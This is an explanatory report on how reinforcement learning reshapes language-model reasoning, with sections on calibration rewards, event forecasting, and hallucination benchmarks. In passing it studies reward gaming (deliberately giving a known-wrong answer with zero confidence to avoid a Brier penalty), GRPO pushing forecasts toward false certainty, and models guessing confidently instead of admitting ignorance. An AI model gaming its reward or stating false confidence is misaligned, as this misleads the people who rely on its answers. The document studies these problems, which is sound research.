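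Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On a test of school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests. Sampling more randomly from the trained models did not close the gap.

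Yue and colleagues also found that the base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was about as low as on the solutions the base model was most likely to write. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models and is limited by them. However, the perplexity test used only two problems, and a solution with low average perplexity can still contain a few unlikely tokens that matter a great deal.

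In contrast, a model distilled from the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Distillation is next-token training, which can raise the probability of tokens the model would never have sampled. The comparison suggests that reward training is limited because the model learns only from its own attempts.

### What next-token training leaves unused

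Tsilivis and colleagues studied a task where reward training succeeds and next-token training alone would need extreme resources. The task is to multiply a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. Some examples show the multiplication one number at a time, and others give only the answer. The step-by-step method is easy to learn, but learning to give the answer in a single step is thought to take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the list.

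In the main experiment, the list had 50 numbers and a quarter of the examples used the long method. After training on about ten million examples, a model that always wrote its most probable token was still right only half the time, no better than guessing. Brief reward training then raised its accuracy to 100 percent.

The model had learned the long method well before the reward training. When it sampled its tokens, it used the long method in 25 percent of its responses, the same share as in the examples, and got those right. It guessed in the other 75 percent, and half of the guesses were right, so about 37.5 percent of all responses were correct by luck. If training keeps only the correct responses, the long method makes up 40 percent of them. Another round raises this to 57 percent, and another to 73 percent. Once the share passes a third, the long method is the most probable text, and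 the model gives the right answer every time if it outputs its most probable text.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this process is efficient provided that long examples are not exponentially rare. The training selected a method the model already used, although the ability looks new if one sees only the most probable output. It also made the model a worse predictor of its original examples, three quarters of which give only the answer. The base model had matched those proportions, as log loss encourages, and this kept it from solving the task reliably.

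In a similar experiment on multiplying two seven-digit numbers, only a tenth of the examples showed the working. None of the three models learned the long method from those examples, and reward training could not make up for that.

### Evidence for new abilities

Clay and colleagues first tested right-or-wrong rewards with a line from a film, then repeated the test with a competition problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9 percent of attempts at first. A right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10.2 percent, while a reward that also gave credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2 percent. With this second reward, the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference solution.

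They also trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct answer, which reduced its success rate to zero. Rewarding intermediate steps taught this copy to earn much of the partial credit, but it still didn't reach the correct answer. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limits people attribute to reinforcement learning come from uninformative rewards. The experiment supports this for one problem, and the researchers already knew its useful steps. A developer who supplies such steps also supplies part of the solution, so the ability doesn't come entirely from the model's own exploration.

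*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar effect in programming, on tasks that the original model did not solve in any attempt. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After this stage, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test, but that was enough for the model to start learning from a reward for passing them all. After long exploration, the model suddenly found the key strategy and eventually solved nearly all the tasks of that type.

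The clearest evidence comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), because the researchers controlled everything the model had read. They invented rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", and pretrained the model on text that applied them one at a time. They then had the model reduce a long string to a particular letter and rewarded it only for ending with that letter. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256 tokens the model could write.

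The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It learned to combine rules, for instance by replacing "bae" directly with "a". No such step appeared in the pretraining text, and the reward didn't require the steps to be valid. Rejection fine-tuning improved results faster at first but then stalled. It trained the model to imitate everything in a successful response, including invalid steps, whereas GRPO also trained it on failed responses.

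The new steps still depended on the pretraining text and on easier training problems. The base model could solve these easier problems, so it did not have to find a complete solution to the hardest ones by chance. The pretraining text also had to contain several reductions in a row. When the researchers kept the overall share of reductions similar but scattered them more through the text, the combined steps did not emerge nearly as well.

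Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logical circuits. They first taught it single steps with supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The final model also used a shortcut that neither stage of training had demonstrated or required, applying it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

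Longer training may also matter. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The developers repeatedly reset the reference model, so the KL penalty did not hold the model close to its starting point. Success at the first attempt rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. These scores don't show whether the model gained new abilities or used old ones more reliably, and the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, ProRL, a related study from the same year, makes the stronger claim that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

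### Selecting steps and building solutions

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in the same experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics problems. The trained models usually did better on the first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen base model rarely solved, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts. Adding programming problems to the mathematics training data reversed the effect of training on how many problems Qwen could solve in one programming test.

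Cheng and colleagues then had a language model sort responses to 240 questions by their basic strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. Reward training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search.

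Sixteen responses are too few to establish that a strategy is new. If the base model used a strategy 5 percent of the time, there would be a 44 percent chance that none of the 16 responses used it. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that the number of solvable problems can rise or fall even if training only changes how often a model uses each strategy in a fixed set. For example, if training raises the probability of a rare but successful strategy from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10 to 64 percent, even though the base model already had the strategy. If training makes the strategy rarer, the chance falls.

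A model can also produce a solution that is new for practical purposes while selecting only familiar tokens. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, 20 of which are real decisions, and at each decision the base model ranks the right token second, with a probability of 0.3. The base model's chance of getting all 20 right is about 1 in 29 billion. If training makes the right choices reliable, it changes only 2 percent of the tokens and never goes beyond the base model's second choice, but the trained model now reliably writes a solution that the base model would almost never write.

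The small token changes that Akgül and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with the new solutions that Abdulsalam and colleagues found. The example also shows why partial credit and easier problems help. A model would have almost no chance of learning all 20 choices if it earned a reward only when every one was correct, but it could learn a few at a time. Whether to call the result selection or a new ability depends partly on whether one counts tokens, strategies or whole solutions.

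### Models with much more reward training

These studies provide little evidence of how far the leading models have moved from their base models. The largest model in them has 32 billion parameters. Akgül and colleagues estimate that most of the reward-trained models they tested cost $6,300 or less to train, and that the most expensive cost about $103,000. Developers of leading models use far more reinforcement learning, including on long tasks that involve software tools. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the comparisons on these models because they cannot sample from the base models.

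Short experiments may also miss abilities that appear late. In the letter-replacement task, successful responses early in training consisted mostly of single steps. Combined steps started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single steps only after about 12,500. A study that stopped at 5,000 would mainly have found the model using familiar steps more reliably. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more reinforcement learning could take a model past its base model. More training could also narrow a model's range further, as the theory of coverage collapse suggests it sometimes will.

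Counting attempts becomes less practical as tasks get longer. If one attempt takes a day of computing, 1,024 attempts take 1,024 days. Even if they all failed, that would only show that the base model's success rate is probably well below 1 percent, and the model could either lack the ability or rarely show it.

### What the size of the change implies

A reward-trained model's outputs may not be predictions even if it keeps almost all of its base model's preferences. In the earlier example of a model that learns from a proof checker, training changes the opening from induction to contradiction because proofs by contradiction succeed more often. After "Assume the opposite", every later token could be exactly what the base model would have predicted, but the whole proof follows from a few words that were reinforced because of their results.

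A model can also lose its value as a predictor even if its preferred tokens stay the same. In the earlier example, where answer A is right 70 percent of the time, reward training raises the model's probability for A from 0.7 to nearly 1. The model goes from perfectly calibrated to severely overconfident, but the measure used by Akgül and colleagues would show no change because A is the preferred token before and after. The comparison of full probabilities in *Sparse but Critical* would show the difference, but averaging over thousands of positions could make it look small.

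The models also agree much of the time simply because most positions in a solution leave little choice. After "2 + 3 =", a program that predicts mathematical writing and one that tries to solve the problem should both write "5". Agreement at such positions therefore does not show which kind of program produced the text. Chess programs that play to win likewise often choose the move a person would have chosen.

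The evidence for selection gives little support to the persona selection model, on which training refines a character that the base model could already simulate, because these experiments mostly selected solutions for being correct rather than for suiting a character. The fact that the options came from a text predictor doesn't explain why the model now picks one of them, just as a diner still makes a choice when ordering from a menu someone else wrote.

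A large change doesn't show that the outputs have become actions, either. On the same 32-billion-parameter model, the Qwen Pilot Team found that supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. Yet supervised fine-tuning trains every token against a target, so the model's outputs remain predictions in the scored sense. Similarly, a base model trained further on French text would still be a predictor, even though its probabilities would change at almost every position.

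Even entirely new steps are not enough to show that a model's outputs are actions rather than predictions. A second network trained to predict the text that the letter-replacement model writes after reinforcement learning would produce the same combined steps, but as predictions of existing text. The original model's steps can be called actions because they solved a problem in its training. Only responses that reached the right letter earned a reward, and combined steps fit within the 256-token limit while single steps did not. Predicting the pretraining text did not require the model to shorten its steps in this way.

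## Rewards that pay for accurate predictions

Reinforcement learning works with any reward that a developer can compute. The letter-replacement model was rewarded for reaching the right letter, but developers can also reward a model for predicting accurately. Several recent methods do this, and some of the resulting outputs are predictions in the scored sense. Whether reward training produces predictions therefore depends on which outputs the reward scores and what it compares them with.

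### Guessing the next token after reasoning

*Reinforcement Pre-Training*, by Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), gives a model the same task as next-token training but lets it reason first. The model sees the first part of an existing text, writes out some reasoning, and then guesses the next token. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 otherwise. A guess may be several tokens long, but all of them must match to earn the reward. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO reinforces the successful ones.

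In one of the paper's examples, a text about vectors breaks off after "we can go over some", and the model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods" as the next word. Its guess can be checked against the word that follows in the text, but the reasoning tokens before the guess have no target, because no text records the right way to think about this. Only the guess at the end of the response is therefore a prediction in the scored sense.

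This prediction is a single best guess with no probability attached. Suppose such texts continue with "examples" 50 percent of the time, "steps" 30 percent and "methods" 20 percent. A model that always guesses "examples" gets an average reward of 0.50, while one that guesses each word in proportion to its frequency gets only 0.38. The new method reintroduces the target token but not the log loss, which in next-token training would lead the model to match those frequencies.

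Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, skipping tokens that a small model could easily predict. On new text of the same kind, the trained model correctly predicted 45.1 percent of the easier test tokens and 23.8 percent of the hard ones. The original model's most probable token was right for 41.6 and 20.4 percent. When the original model had to reason before predicting, it was right for only 3.3 and 1.4 percent, so it first had to learn how to do the task.

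After ordinary RLVR, the new model solved 58.3 percent of a set of test problems, while the original model solved 52.7 percent after the same RLVR. The comparison of next-token accuracy did not include a model with further next-token training on the same problems, so some of the gain in next-token accuracy could come from familiarity with this kind of text.

### Rewarding reasoning that improves a prediction

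Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, bring back the logarithm as well. Their method doesn't ask for a guess. The model writes some reasoning, and the training procedure reads off the probability that the model then gives to the real next token. It compares this with the probability from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that has not reasoned. The reward is

*log( probability with reasoning ) − log( probability without reasoning )*

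If the copy gives the real token a probability of 0.2 and the reasoning raises it to 0.5, the reward is about +0.92. If the reasoning lowers it to 0.1 instead, the reward is about −0.69. Training makes the first piece of reasoning more likely and the second less likely.

This reward discourages overconfidence, unlike a reward for correct guesses. In the example with three continuations, suppose the copy gives them the right probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Reasoning that led the model to give "examples" 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each would receive an average reward of about −1.28. The same reasoning would score well under the method of Dong and colleagues, because the model would guess "examples" nearly every time.

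Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward equals how much the reasoning reduces log loss. The method therefore scores the next token's probability as next-token training does, but it applies the update only to the reasoning tokens. Training selects these tokens for their results, as it selects the opening of a proof. In this respect the reasoning fits the action view, even though its only purpose is to improve the prediction of text.

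The small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 30.3 percent on a set of mathematics and science tests. It averaged 30.9 percent after further next-token training on a billion tokens, and 36.0 percent after RLP on the same text instead. The RLP model kept its lead after all three models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. It then averaged 42.5 percent, compared with 39.9 percent for the model with further next-token training and 39.3 percent for the original base model.

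Writing out reasoning takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also compared the methods with equal compute. Next-token training could then use about 35 times as much text, but RLP still averaged 43.4 percent against 38.0. RLP also beat the method of Dong and colleagues with equal compute, by 42.9 percent to 35.7. These tests measure problem solving, and the results suggest that reasoning that helps a model predict text is useful for other things too. They don't show how well calibrated the trained model is.

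### Rewarding a stated confidence

Both of these methods need existing text to predict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead reward a model for knowing how likely its own answer is to be right. The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is

*outcome − (q − outcome)²*

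The squared part, called the Brier penalty, is the same penalty used for the rain forecasts. If an answer is right 70 percent of the time, the penalty again averages 0.21 when the model states 0.7, and it averages 0.30 when the model states 1. The average reward is therefore 0.49 for the honest statement and 0.40 for the overconfident one. A plain right-or-wrong reward averages 0.70 whatever confidence the model states, so it doesn't discourage a false claim of certainty.

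The model also chooses the answer, so if the reward were only the Brier penalty, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Levi's bet has the same weakness, since someone who controls an outcome can make it easy to predict.

Giving a point for a correct answer closes the loophole. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model earns the highest average reward by stating confidence *p*, and that reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Because *p*² increases with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

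Damani and colleagues prove this and show that log loss could not replace the Brier penalty, although both are proper scoring rules. Suppose the model's best answer is right half the time. With log loss, giving that answer with an honest confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it has an upper limit.

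They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of these paragraphs in two thirds of the examples. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
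|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The error of 0.37 is what a model would get by claiming certainty every time, since 63 percent of the answers were right. Asking that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward. In a similar experiment on mathematics, the new reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets the error remained large, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

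Training calibrates the confidence the model writes, rather than its token probabilities. If an answer is right 70 percent of the time, the best policy is to write "0.7" every time, so the probability of those tokens approaches 1. The written 0.7 is a prediction in the scored sense, because the answer key settles whether the answer is right and the reward penalises the gap between that result and the written number. The token probability of nearly 1 doesn't predict anything outside the model. By contrast, base models tend to be well calibrated in how often they repeat an answer, but the base model used here was very bad at stating its confidence.

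### Forecasting real events

A model has no such control over the outcome if the question is about the outside world. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. A 14-billion-parameter model read each question along with news headlines from before a chosen forecast date, reasoned, and wrote a probability. The reward was the negative of the Brier penalty. The events had already happened, but the model saw each question only once, in chronological order. For all 1,265 test questions, the forecast date came after the last training question had been settled.

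| Forecaster | Average Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

A forecaster who always said 50 percent would have a Brier penalty of 0.25. After training on 10,000 market questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones, the model became more accurate and better calibrated. It also beat o1, a leading model at the time that was probably much larger. The market was still far more accurate than any of the models.

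Standard GRPO distorts proper scoring rules, so using one was not enough to produce honest forecasts. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening, and the model samples two forecasts, 0.9 and 1.0. Their average penalties are 0.09 and 0.10, so the honest forecast is better. But GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in a group of two always makes the advantages +1 and −1. The forecast of 1.0 gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of +0.8. Before the division, its reward is usually higher than the other forecast's by only 0.01 and occasionally lower by 0.19, but the division removes this difference in size.

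Turtel and colleagues saw this effect in training. With standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One forecast was a probability of 0 that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. When the researchers left out the division, only 7.9 percent of forecasts were that extreme, although some of the model's reasoning became gibberish. The update rule, as well as the scoring rule, therefore affects whether a reward produces calibrated predictions.

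*Future-as-Label* (2026) presents *Foresight Learning*, a method that extends RLVR to outcomes that arrive after a long delay and that the model does not control. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on questions about future events. It generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and computes the rewards once the results are known. Its developers report that the forecasts improve over time.

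In a live system, the answers cannot leak into the model's training text or the news it reads. The system also partly meets Sutton's objection that language models do not adjust when the world surprises them, because it adjusts daily, though not during a conversation. Its forecasts, like a weather service's, are predictions in both the scored sense and the belief sense.

### The final answer as a single best guess

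Ordinary RLVR does not reward a stated probability, but some of the model's outputs may still be predictions of a simpler kind. When a program labels a photograph "cat", statisticians call the label a prediction even though it carries no probability. The final answer to a mathematics problem is similar, because the reward depends on whether it matches an answer key that was fixed beforehand and that the model cannot change. Damani and colleagues also call a model's answer its prediction, and treat the confidence separately.

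A final answer of this kind is a prediction in the scored sense. In the example where A is right 70 percent of the time, a model that always answers A makes the best single guess. Its probability of nearly 1 for A shows only that it always makes the same guess. The model would be overconfident if that probability were read as the chance that A is right, but the reward does not train the probability to match that chance.

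Working out the answer to a sum, as people do, usually gives the same result as predicting the answer key, but the two differ when the key is wrong. If a key contained the same mistake throughout, a model trained on it would get more reward by learning the mistake than by calculating correctly.

The reasoning before the answer is still not a prediction in this sense. It resembles the calculations inside the photograph program, which help to produce a label but have no correct labels of their own. The argument also doesn't apply to outputs without an answer key, such as most programs and proofs, or the conversational replies that a reward model scores. Within RLVR, short answers are therefore the best candidates for predictions, while programs are better described as actions.

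### Guessing when the model does not know

A single best guess looks the same whether it has a 99 percent or a 5 percent chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Base models produce such errors even when they predict well. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, its best prediction spreads probability over every date in the year, so a date sampled from that prediction will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that well-calibrated base models must make some errors of this kind. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they would expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

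Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this grading, so developers who train models to do well on these tests may be encouraging them to guess.

One proposal is to tell the model a confidence threshold *t*, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and subtract *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with a 70 percent chance of being right would then average 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2 points, so the model should decline. An answer with a 95 percent chance would average +0.5. If a model follows this rule well, giving an answer indicates that it estimates its chance of being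 right to be at least 90 percent.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions that measures both how well models recall facts and whether they decline questions they would otherwise get wrong. In its net score, a wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining leaves the score unchanged, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 150 wrong and declines the other 150 has a hallucination rate of 50 percent, although it got only 15 percent of the questions wrong.

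Leading models differ greatly on this measure. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists for the current version is 4 percent, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent on the earlier version for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. A low rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

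Knowing more facts does not necessarily make a model guess less. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57 percent, but a hallucination rate of 86 percent, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Guessing can also fall sharply without a large gain in knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

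These figures show how widely models vary but not why. A reward that penalises wrong answers could lower the rate, but so could supervised training on examples of declining to answer, or different instructions to the model.
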